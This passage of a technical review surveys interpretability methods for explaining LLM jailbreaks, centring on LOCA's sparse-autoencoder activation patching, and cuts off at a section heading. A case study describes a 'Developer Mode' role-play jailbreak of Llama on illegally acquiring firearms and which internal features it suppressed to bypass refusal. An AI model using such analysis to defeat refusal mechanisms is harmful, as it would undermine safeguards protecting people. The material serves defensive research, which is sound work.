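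Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients predict the effect of removing a single feature in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's strength across many prompts, was right in 17% to 35% of these cases.

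Part of this gap arose because the test had the probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it often predicted no change for features active at other tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong. The gradient also had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the effect, reducing the average error by 11% to 30% compared with the probe. But its high rate of correct signs matters for a search like LOCA's, because a patch with the wrong sign would move the output away from the refusal.

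The same study shows how far a feature can move before the gradient stops being useful. For small changes, the predictions matched the measured effects almost exactly. When the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, nearly all the predictions still had the right direction. At five times that size, most were wrong by more than half. LOCA moves a component only to a value it takes in another run, so its patches should mostly stay in the range where the predictions hold, but steering at a large scale may go beyond it.

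### Combining estimates with exact tests

A small number of exact tests can be run quickly, so a search can use the first-order scores to shortlist candidates and then test those exactly. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching in this way, as a filter before activation patching. LOCA skips the exact tests and applies the patch with the best score. At the assumed 50 runs a second, testing the 50 best-scoring candidates would add about a second to each step, and would keep the search from choosing a patch whose score greatly overstated its effect. The search would still miss any patch whose score was too low for the shortlist.

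Exact tests can also improve the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They tested a small sample exactly and added the median error to all the remaining estimates. They used the rest of their computing time to run exact tests on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same total computing time only to test the components with the largest estimates.

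This would be less useful for finding patches than one would expect from the numbers, because adding the same amount to every untested estimate leaves their order unchanged, and a greedy search depends mainly on which candidate ranks first. Zhang and colleagues also learned a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same kind, which can change the order. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions. But it requires a series of similar prompts, while LOCA is meant for a single jailbreak that may not resemble any other.

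### Computing time

Kumar and Ahuja report that LOCA takes 7 seconds to choose 20 patches, while each of the two adapted methods takes 2 seconds. LOCA is slower because it runs the model forwards and backwards again after every patch, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of patches. If it stops as soon as the output flips, it needs only about six patches on Llama. Choosing these should take roughly 2 seconds, about as long as the less accurate adapted methods take.

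All of Kumar and Ahuja's main experiments on Llama, including the two rival methods, took less than ten hours on one GPU. Gemma 3 needed two GPUs because it has 27 billion parameters. If a model has a suitable sparse autoencoder at several layers, repeating the search at each layer therefore takes little compute. Most of the work is finding out what the patched features represent, which Kumar and Ahuja describe as slow and error-prone for Llama's early layers.

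## What does it mean to patch along a sparse autoencoder feature?

LOCA changes an activation along a feature's decoder direction, but it never uses the sparse autoencoder's encoder. It measures how much of each activation lies along that direction. Kumar and Ahuja report the results as changes in "concept strength", which, despite the similar name, differs from the activation strength that the encoder assigns to a feature. A feature can have an activation strength of zero in both runs and still show a change in "concept strength".

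### Components and feature strengths

Let $h$ be the target run's activation at one token, $h_{\text{ref}}$ the matching reference activation, and $v$ a decoder direction of length one. LOCA computes the patched activation as

$$\tilde h = h - vv^\top h + vv^\top h_{\text{ref}}$$

The second term removes the component of $h$ along $v$, and the third puts the reference component in its place. This operation, called a component patch, leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

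Cunningham and colleagues used a different operation, which could be called a strength patch. They ran the encoder on both activations, read off the feature's strengths $f$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$, and added the difference:

$$\tilde h = h + (f_{\text{ref}} - f)\,v$$

We get the same result if we encode $h$, change $f$ to $f_{\text{ref}}$, decode the edited list and add back the reconstruction error. Without the error term, the activation would change even when $f$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ were equal, because the decoder doesn't rebuild $h$ exactly.

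Both patches move the activation along $v$, but often by different amounts. In Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so a feature's strength is its component minus a threshold, or zero if the component is below the threshold. With an invented threshold of 2, the two patches compare as follows.

| Component in target and reference | Strength in target and reference | Move in a component patch | Move in a strength patch |
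|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the feature is inactive in both runs, so a strength patch changes nothing, but LOCA would still record an increase of 1. If the encoder has its own directions, as in the SAE formula that Kumar and Ahuja give, the two moves can differ even when the feature is active in both runs.

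To see where the extra movement comes from, write both activations as the SAE's sum of features plus error, and take the component of their difference along feature $i$:

$$(h_{\text{ref}} - h)^\top v_i = \Delta f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta f_j\, v_j^\top v_i + \Delta\varepsilon^\top v_i$$

Here $\Delta$ means the reference value minus the target value. The first term is the strength patch. The sum collects changes in other features whose directions overlap with $v_i$, and the last term is the part of the change in reconstruction error that lies along $v_i$. The decoder's constant offset cancels because it is the same in both runs.

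When Kumar and Ahuja report that a patch raised a feature for harmful requests by 1.50, they mean that the activation's component along the feature's direction rose by 1.50. The feature may have been active in both runs, in one or in neither. Running the SAE's encoder on the two stored activations would show which, without another run of the model.

The check could help explain one puzzling result. In LOCA's five-patch explanation at layer 3, the last patch restores refusal by increasing a feature that activates most on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misread the feature. It may also have been inactive in both runs, with its component rising only because other features changed.

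Both operations are defensible. A component patch sets a measurable quantity in the model to the value it had in the other run, and a badly trained encoder can't distort that value. A strength patch fits the feature's label better, because people label features by looking at texts where the encoder gives the feature a high strength.

### Overlapping directions

Many directions in a dictionary of 131,072 features must overlap, because the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 dimensions. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, the root-mean-square cosine between two of them would be about 0.015. One overlap of that size hardly matters, but a component adds up the overlaps with every feature that changed, and related features can overlap much more.

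When directions overlap, one patch can also disturb another at the same token. Suppose the target activation is (1, 0), the reference activation is (0, 1), and the search has chosen the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

1. The component along (1, 0) is 1 in the target run and 0 in the reference run. Patching it gives (0, 0).
2. The component of (0, 0) along (0.6, 0.8) is 0, and the reference component is 0.8. Patching it adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (0.48, 0.64).

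The component along (1, 0) is now 0.48, although the first patch had set it to its reference value of 0. Patching in the opposite order gives a different activation.

| Procedure | Result | Component along (1, 0) | Component along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0), then (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8), then (1, 0) | (0, 0.16) | 0 | 0.128 |
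| Both together | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reference run | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

LOCA avoids the problem by patching all the chosen directions at a token together. It first applies a QR decomposition, a standard procedure that converts a set of directions into perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space. In the example, the procedure keeps (1, 0). It then subtracts from (0.6, 0.8) the part that lies along (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescales this to (0, 1). If $Q$ is the matrix with these perpendicular vectors as columns, the joint patch is

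$$\tilde h = h + QQ^\top(h_{\text{ref}} - h)$$

The component along each chosen direction now equals its reference value, whatever the order of the patches. Strength patches don't need this step because each adds a fixed amount, so their order never matters, but they don't generally bring the components to their reference values.

Adding the second direction to a patch along (1, 0) moves the activation from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a change along neither of the two chosen directions. If the second direction were (0.96, 0.28), almost the same as the first, the joint patch would still copy the whole activation, because the two directions would still span the plane. A reader who saw two nearly synonymous labels would not expect so large a change.

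It also affects the search, because LOCA scores each candidate as if the activation moves along that candidate's own direction. In the example, the score for the second patch is calculated for a move to (0.48, 0.64), but the joint patch moves the activation to (0, 1). The prediction could therefore be wrong even if the rest of the model were linear. Scoring only the part of each direction perpendicular to those already patched would fix this.

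The QR step has no effect when the patches fall on different tokens. In the jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja describe in detail, the two patches at layer 11 are at different positions, as are the five at layer 3, so the step changed nothing there.

### When the information is in the reconstruction error

A strength patch can only change what the SAE has encoded. In the same example, an SAE with these two features can represent the target (1, 0) perfectly, with strengths of 1 and 0. Representing the reference (0, 1) perfectly would take a strength of −0.75 on the first feature, but strengths can't be negative. The closest the SAE can get is (0.48, 0.64), with a strength of 0.8 on the second feature alone. Patching both strengths therefore takes the activation only to (0.48, 0.64). The remaining gap, (−0.48, 0.36), is the reconstruction error of the reference activation.

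In general, patching the strength of every feature produces

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{ref}} - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the errors in the target and reference runs. If the information that decides the output is in the errors, no set of strength patches will flip it. Cunningham and colleagues ran into a limit of this kind. Their sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, and the KL divergence from the reference output levelled off at a higher value, however many features they patched.

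Marks and colleagues keep track of the error by giving it its own node at each token position in their circuits for Pythia 70M, alongside the feature nodes. They estimate the error node's effect the same way they estimate a feature's, by asking what would happen if it took its value from the other run. A large effect means that the dictionary hasn't made an important part of the activation readable.

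The errors in their SAEs accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but the model performed so badly without the residual-stream errors that variance is a poor guide to importance. Unlike a feature, an error node in Pythia 70M is an unlabelled vector of 512 numbers, so a circuit that includes one is partly unexplained.

LOCA has no error node, but it can still patch part of the SAE's errors because it works with components of the activation difference along decoder directions. This makes flips easier to find but can make the explanation misleading. Suppose the SAE gives each feature the same strength in both runs, so the activations differ only in their errors. The difference will still have components along many decoder directions, and LOCA will pick the one with the best score. Its explanation will then attribute to a feature a difference that the dictionary failed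 to represent.

A search could guard against this by using strength patches and adding one candidate per token that replaces the target's error with the reference's. For a 200-token prompt, this would add 200 candidates to about 26 million. If the search kept selecting these error patches, the researcher would know that the dictionary was inadequate for that jailbreak.

### Principal components and supervised directions

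Whether SAE features are good units for patching depends on what they are compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compared them with principal components at layer 11 of Pythia 410M, a small model. They used sentences like one in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, where the model has to supply the name that appears only once.

Besides needing fewer patches, SAE features reached a given KL divergence with a smaller total change to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so having more directions was not enough to produce it. This was early evidence for SAEs, but it came from one simple task. The experiment also used one ordering of the features for all the sentences, whereas LOCA chooses new patches for each prompt.

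A harder comparison is with directions that researchers build by hand for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such directions for the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small. They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names first appear. To get a direction for "Mary is the other name", they averaged the activations over all sentences where that was true and subtracted the overall average. To change the name, they subtracted the vector for the old name and added the vector for the new one.

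With these supervised edits, one swap per attribute usually gave the same prediction as copying the whole activation from a sentence with the new attribute. Agreement was above 80% throughout. High agreement is less impressive for the repeated name, because the predictions often agreed without any edit.

SAEs did worse, especially those trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the name to be predicted, by editing up to six features in SAEs trained only on sentences of this type. With the web-text SAEs, they often had to edit 32 or more features for a noticeable effect, and some of these edits discarded nearly everything the SAE had encoded. In a control experiment, SAEs trained on the task sentences but with random, fixed decoder directions did about as well as the web-text SAEs.

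The same problem could affect LOCA, which also applies general dictionaries to one specific behaviour. However, the numbers of patches aren't comparable. Makelov and colleagues chose the features that brought the activation closest to the reference activation, while LOCA chooses patches for their predicted effect on the output. Most of the difference between two activations may be irrelevant to the output. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, and researchers have since developed better training methods.

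Their study found two ways in which a dictionary can fail to offer a useful direction:

- In feature occlusion, a concept with larger activations crowds out a smaller one. One attention head used both names, and removing either had a similar effect on the output. The SAEs learned features for many of the names to be predicted but for few of the repeated ones, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers artificially shrank the dominant vectors, features for the repeated names began to appear.
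- In over-splitting, an SAE divides a concept with only two values into many features with no clear interpretation. The order of the names is such a concept, and a single supervised swap was enough to change it.

Occlusion could affect explanations of jailbreaks if a small part of the activation strongly influences refusal. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a separate feature for that part would improve reconstruction only slightly, so the SAE may not learn one.

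Supervised directions are not a practical replacement for SAEs here, because computing them requires knowing which attributes matter. Makelov and colleagues knew this from earlier research on the same task in GPT-2, but someone investigating an unfamiliar jailbreak doesn't know what to average over.

### Patching single neurons

Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP neuron multiplies its activation $a_k$ by a fixed vector $w_k$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Replacing its activation with the reference value changes the MLP's output $m$ to

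$$\tilde m = m + (a_{k,\text{ref}} - a_k)\,w_k$$

This has the same form as a strength patch, but $a_k$ is a number that the model itself computes.

Early comparisons suggested that explaining a behaviour with neurons would take far too many of them. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes in their feature circuits explained most of Pythia 70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They noted that the error nodes give feature circuits an unfair advantage in this comparison.

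Arora and colleagues traced the gap mainly to what earlier studies had counted as a neuron. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its hidden units together. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features by estimating effects with a better method, RelP, which treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task almost completely.

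A small circuit is more useful if people can understand its parts. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

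Shone and Dunlap support the view that neurons are interpretable. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to compare patches made at different depths.

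Their most relevant result for minimal explanations is less encouraging, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. If refusal works the same way, each neuron patch could be easy to interpret, but the full set could be too long to be a useful explanation.

Measurements of how many neurons a model uses also suggest long lists, although they test whether all of a model's predictions are preserved, which is much more demanding than flipping one. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, and LOCA's experiments include a chat model of the same size from that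 family. Flipping one prediction can take very few neurons, as with Yavuz's groups of four or fewer.

Neurons also don't cover everything that LOCA can patch. The residual stream at layer 11 contains what every earlier layer has added, including information that attention has brought from other tokens. A search over neurons would have to include all the earlier MLPs, about 158,000 neurons per token in the first 11 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and would still miss what attention added. Kumar and Ahuja did not try neurons, so it is unknown whether neurons would give shorter or clearer explanations of jailbreaks than SAE features.

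### Concepts that curve

SAE features and neurons both represent a concept as a direction with an amount, which doesn't fit some concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 19 activations in Llama-3.1-8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures lay on curved, low-dimensional shapes, or manifolds. Days of the week, for instance, form a loop. Moving activations from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly to match.

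In the worked example, suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two days on a circle of radius 1. Patching the direction (1, 0) alone moves the activation to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Two separate patches move it to (0.48, 0.64), which is still inside the circle. Only the joint patch puts it back on the circle, at the reference day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with a single SAE feature is often unreliable.

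An SAE can represent such a circle with two features that span its plane, both active for most days, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, dividing some parts of a shape more finely than necessary and covering other parts with several redundant features. They prove that a small group of features can capture the whole shape if reconstruction is good and the dictionary's directions overlap little enough. For a circle, every pair of directions would need a cosine below one third.

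They also use this to explain why two SAEs trained on the same model often contain different features. Many sets of short stretches cover the same circle equally well, so the SAEs can differ without either being wrong. Retraining the SAE could therefore change which features appear in LOCA's explanation of a given jailbreak.

One remedy is to patch groups of features together. Bhalla and colleagues find groups in an existing SAE by looking for features that tend to activate together or exclude one another. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into training instead. Its dictionaries for vision models consist of blocks of directions, and the concepts they recover typically have two to four dimensions. LOCA's joint formula would work unchanged for a block, with $Q$ spanning the block. The number of patches would then mean something different, since one patch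 could change four components at once.

Kumar and Ahuja hope that modelling the concepts behind jailbreaks as manifolds would make LOCA's explanations easier to interpret. Nobody has yet shown that these concepts are curved. Days and colours vary continuously in an obvious way, but it is less clear how a concept such as "this request is harmful" would.

### Training data and dictionary width

An SAE learns directions that help it reconstruct its training data, so the choice of data determines which patches are possible. Kumar and Ahuja used existing SAEs for all four of their models:

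| Model | SAEs | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Gemma Scope, from Google | Web pages, code and scientific articles, with activations from the base model |
| Llama 3.1 | By Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen | A mix of pre-training text, chats and misaligned data |
| Qwen 3 | Qwen-Scope | Not described by Kumar and Ahuja |

A base model is the model before its developers train it to hold conversations and refuse requests. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on base models transferred reasonably well to the chat versions. That result describes average performance, and an SAE can perform well on average without having a direction for something specific to chats.

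Refusal seems especially likely to involve such directions. In the example with two patches at layer 11 of Llama, the first is at the word "assistant" in the chat template, just before the reply. The patched feature activates on this word after harmful requests. Ordinary web text contains few or no chat templates, so an SAE trained only on it would probably not have learned this feature. Kumar and Ahuja say they found Llama's patches much easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, and attribute this to the chat data. They describe the impression as anecdotal. The models also differ, so testing this explanation would require SAEs trained on different data for the same model.

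The dictionary's width, or number of features, also matters. A narrow dictionary might have one direction for harmful requests, while a wide one might have separate directions for violence, fraud and drugs. The wide dictionary can describe a jailbreak more precisely, but its closely related directions are easy to mistake for one another when patching a component.

Suppose the directions for violence and fraud have a cosine of 0.9, and the only difference between the two runs is that the violence feature is stronger by 2 in the refused request. The component along the fraud direction then differs by 1.8, although the fraud feature hasn't changed. Patching along the fraud direction raises the component along the violence direction by 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, or 81% of the full difference. If the gradient slightly favours the fraud direction, LOCA will choose it, and the patch may well restore refusal.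 We would then conclude that the jailbreak had hidden a request about fraud, when the request was about violence. A strength patch would avoid this mistake, because the fraud feature has the same strength in both runs.

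## How are the patched features interpreted?

An SAE feature is a numbered entry with a direction. A person or a language model gives it a label, which is a short description in ordinary language, such as "requests about fraud". LOCA's search doesn't use labels, so a wrong one can't stop a patch from restoring refusal. But people use the labels to understand the explanation, so a wrong one can make the whole explanation wrong. For example, it could lead someone to blame fraud for a jailbreak that was about violence.

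### Where labels come from

The usual method is to run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and look for what those places have in common. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. For each feature, they picked the 20 fragments with the highest activation strengths, showed five to GPT-4 with the strength at every token, and asked it when the feature activates.

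Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made automatic labelling cheap enough for whole dictionaries. They give the labelling model 40 short excerpts per feature, which costs about $200 per million features. They found that labels based only on the strongest activations are precise but fit the weaker ones badly, while labels based on the full range can be too broad to be useful. LOCA may patch a feature at a token where its activation is far from its maximum, and a label based on the strongest activations is least reliable there.

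Kumar and Ahuja interpreted their patches using Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers can look up the features of many open models, along with the texts that activate them and automatically written labels.

One can also label a feature by the output tokens it promotes. The simplest way is to treat the decoder direction $v$ as if it were the model's final activation:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

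Here LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the result into logits. The highest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two methods complement each other. The feature is active in texts about business competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, the two observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

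Minimal Causal Explanations of Model Behaviour from Sparse Activation Patching compares two kinds of label for 100 features, one based on the texts that activate a feature and the other on the tokens it promotes. It uses only labels that passed tests of both activation and effect. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept than the activating texts did, and for another 23% the labels described complementary aspects. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

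### Scoring a label

A good label should let someone predict where the feature will be active in new text. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the label, had it guess the feature's strength at each token of ten new fragments, and correlated the guesses with the real strengths. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less compute. Two of these are detection, in which a language model decides from the label whether an excerpt activates the feature, and fuzzing, in which it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label. Of the tests they compared with human ratings, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69.

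These scores can be misleadingly high. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The excerpts that activated a feature were nearly always cropped so that its peak fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut. But a score that a rule can reach without the label is poor evidence for the label. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that such a rule reaches on the same test. Another control is to shuffle the labels between features. On ordinary text without the shortcut, one scorer's predictions correlated with the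 true activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones.

Even an accurate label may not identify its feature, because many features can fit the same description, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out. Kumar and Ahuja describe one of their patched features as active on "generally harmless text", which could apply to many of the features in any dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test that adds texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

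None of these tests measures what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe this effect by having a model write text while they raised the labelled feature's activation, and again while they raised that of each of two random features. A second model then used the label to identify which text came from the labelled feature. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes usually did better on this test, while labels based on the texts that activate it did better at predicting activation. Labels that combined the two sources generally did best on both tasks. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for predicting the effects of intervention. A high activation score is therefore not evidence that a label describes what a patch does.

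### Two explanations of one jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja examine one successful jailbreak of Llama in detail. The prompt is more than 600 tokens long and tells the model it is in a privileged "Developer Mode". The underlying request is about acquiring firearms illegally, which Llama refuses when asked plainly. The table shows LOCA's patches at two layers, in the order it applied them.

| Layer | Patched token | Where the feature is active | Change in component | KL divergence afterwards |
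|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the chat template | On this word after harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation late in the user's message | After requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 (refusal) |
| 3 | "fabric", the start of "fabricating" | On generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant", in the chat template | On text about newsletters, cookies and logging in | −0.39 | 2.71 |
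| 3 | The same late punctuation as at layer 11 | On full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | The same feature as in the previous row | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | On this marker after generally harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 (refusal) |

Kumar and Ahuja interpret the layer 11 patches as evidence that the jailbreak worked in two ways: it suppressed a refusal concept tied to harmful prompts, and it made the model treat operating in Developer Mode like answering harmless questions about code. They take the first layer 3 patch as evidence that the model treated making up information as harmless. They think most of the remaining layer 3 patches undo an increase in harmless concepts. The exception is the last patch, whose feature they think they have probably misinterpreted.

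Kumar and Ahuja measured the changes in the components, the divergence after each patch, and the flip in the output. These measurements also give an idea of how much each patch contributed. The searches at layers 3 and 11 start from the same unpatched run, and the divergence at layer 3 was still 4.03 after one patch. Unless that patch increased the divergence, the first patch at layer 11 must have produced more than four fifths of the total reduction there, although the output flipped only after the second patch.

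The connection to Developer Mode is an inference. The component at "assistant" was 1.50 lower in the jailbreak than in the plain request, but the patch doesn't show which part of the long prompt lowered it. It could have been the role-play or the amount of other text. The activating texts link the second feature to requests for code, but Kumar and Ahuja's explanation, that the model treated the request as harmless because it resembled a request for code, is also an inference. Alternatively, the word "developer" may activate code-related features whether or not the text is harmless.

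The layer 3 reading has much less support. A feature with no clear pattern provides little evidence about what the model believed, and text about newsletters has no obvious connection to refusal. The positions are more informative than the labels, because LOCA patched "assistant" and the same late punctuation mark at both layers. One could apply the five layer 3 patches and measure the two layer 11 components again. If those components moved towards their values in the refused run, the clearer labels at layer 11 would help explain what the layer 3 patches do.

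### Activation in a corpus and effect at one token

A feature's label summarises thousands of tokens from many texts, so it may not explain why patching the feature at one token in one prompt has an effect. The same feature can matter for different reasons in different places, because its effect depends on which later layers use it and on the rest of the prompt.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the input, from output features, which mainly promote certain output tokens. In Gemma 2, few features did both. Input features were common in the first half of the layers, and output features in the last third. One early feature is active on the word "primary", but raising it moderately did not steer the text towards that word. At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from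 "primary". Layers 3 and 11 are both in the first half of Llama's 32 layers, so if Llama is similar, the labels in the case study mostly describe what the features detect and leave out the later steps through which they affect refusal.

A feature's label can even suggest the opposite of its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of a small Qwen model that is active when the model adds a disclaimer about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, but none did when they raised the feature strongly. At half that strength, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although most of these answers were not fully coherent.

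They also found that labels for single features can miss what several features do together. When they lowered any one of three features alone, the model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre. When they lowered all three, the model replaced ingredients and other content words with placeholders. Changes of a similar size in random directions almost never had this effect. LOCA's explanations are also sets of patches, so interpreting the labels one by one could miss a joint effect. However, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made large changes at every token, whereas LOCA changes a few tokens to values from another run, so such extreme reversals and breakdowns are less likely with LOCA.

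A feature may also be active in one place because of something elsewhere in the input. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature in an image model that was strongest on a patch of background. It was activated by a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, together with a frowning face. Attention in a language model similarly moves information between tokens. The word "assistant" is the same in every chat, so the feature that LOCA raised on that token must be responding to what came before it.

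### Features that split or absorb one another

In a large dictionary, one concept may be split among several features with similar directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features closely aligned with a probe for some behaviour tend to steer the model about equally well. LOCA's choice among such features may be nearly arbitrary, as it may be with violence and fraud. Listing the features with the most similar directions next to each patched feature would show whether its label is specific to it.

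Absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates it in a small artificial dataset where one concept occurs only when a more general one does. The SAE learned a feature for the specific concept, but that feature's direction also included the general concept. The feature for the general concept then stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present.

Suppose the general concept is "harmful request", with direction (1, 0), and the specific one adds "about weapons", with direction (0, 1). A refused request about weapons has the activation (1, 1). Representing it with these two features takes a total strength of 2, but a single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the single feature.

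Suppose a jailbreak lowers the activation to (0, 0). Patching along the feature direction (0.71, 0.71) restores both concepts, but the feature's label will probably refer only to weapons. A reader would conclude that the jailbreak had hidden the topic of weapons, even if refusal depended only on harmfulness. Checking the general feature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that feature is inactive in both runs.

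### What lowering a feature means

Five of the seven patches in the case study lower a component. With an ordinary SAE, this doesn't show that the patches remove a concept or add its opposite. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the SAE can't represent a concept and its opposite with the same feature. *AbsTopK* (2025) explains that a pair of opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, needs two features that point in opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a single feature that can take either sign, so that the SAE doesn't split a concept in two.

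For LOCA, lowering the component along $v$ by 1.48 is the same operation as raising the component along $-v$ by 1.48. Both descriptions give the same first-order score, because reversing the direction flips the sign of both factors in it. If the dictionary contains a feature close to $-v$, the explanation could have described the same patch as strengthening that feature instead. An analyst should look for such a feature and check its activating texts before concluding that the patch works by weakening the idea of a request for code.

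### Newer ways to write labels

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) produces labels without using activating texts. A feature's decoder direction is added to the activations of a language model trained to describe such directions in words. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels. For features not used in training, its labels agreed with carefully filtered Neuronpedia labels 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set. Without the training, agreement was below 3%.

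The method can also describe two directions at once. For the features "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it produced "love of coffee". This could be useful when LOCA patches several directions at the same token. Reversing a direction usually gave a related meaning instead of the opposite. For example, "lessons learned" became "lesson plan". Meng, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a label can agree with Neuronpedia and still be wrong, because their model may have learned the same mistakes.

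*SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a labelling model with feedback on whether texts that fit its labels activate the feature. In one of its examples, Neuronpedia labels a feature as third-person singular verbs, but sentences written to fit that label failed to activate it because the real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

Research on images suggests that people who label features should also see the effects of changing them. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered features in two vision models and converted the changed activations back into pictures. One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers, but also seemed to depend on the bird's pose. Raising it turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

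The researchers then asked a language model to predict which of two similar images would activate a feature more strongly. The table gives the language model's accuracy for one set of bird photographs and one of the vision models.

| What the language model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images that strongly activate the feature | 66.3% |
| The same, plus pictures of the intervention | 68.2% |
| The same, plus images that barely activate it | 73.0% |
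| All three | 74.8% |

Adding the intervention to the other two kinds of evidence helped by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. The images that barely activated the feature helped more, and equivalent text examples are easy to collect. The interventions were also imprecise, since changing a single feature moved its measured strength in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

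### A test for labels within an explanation

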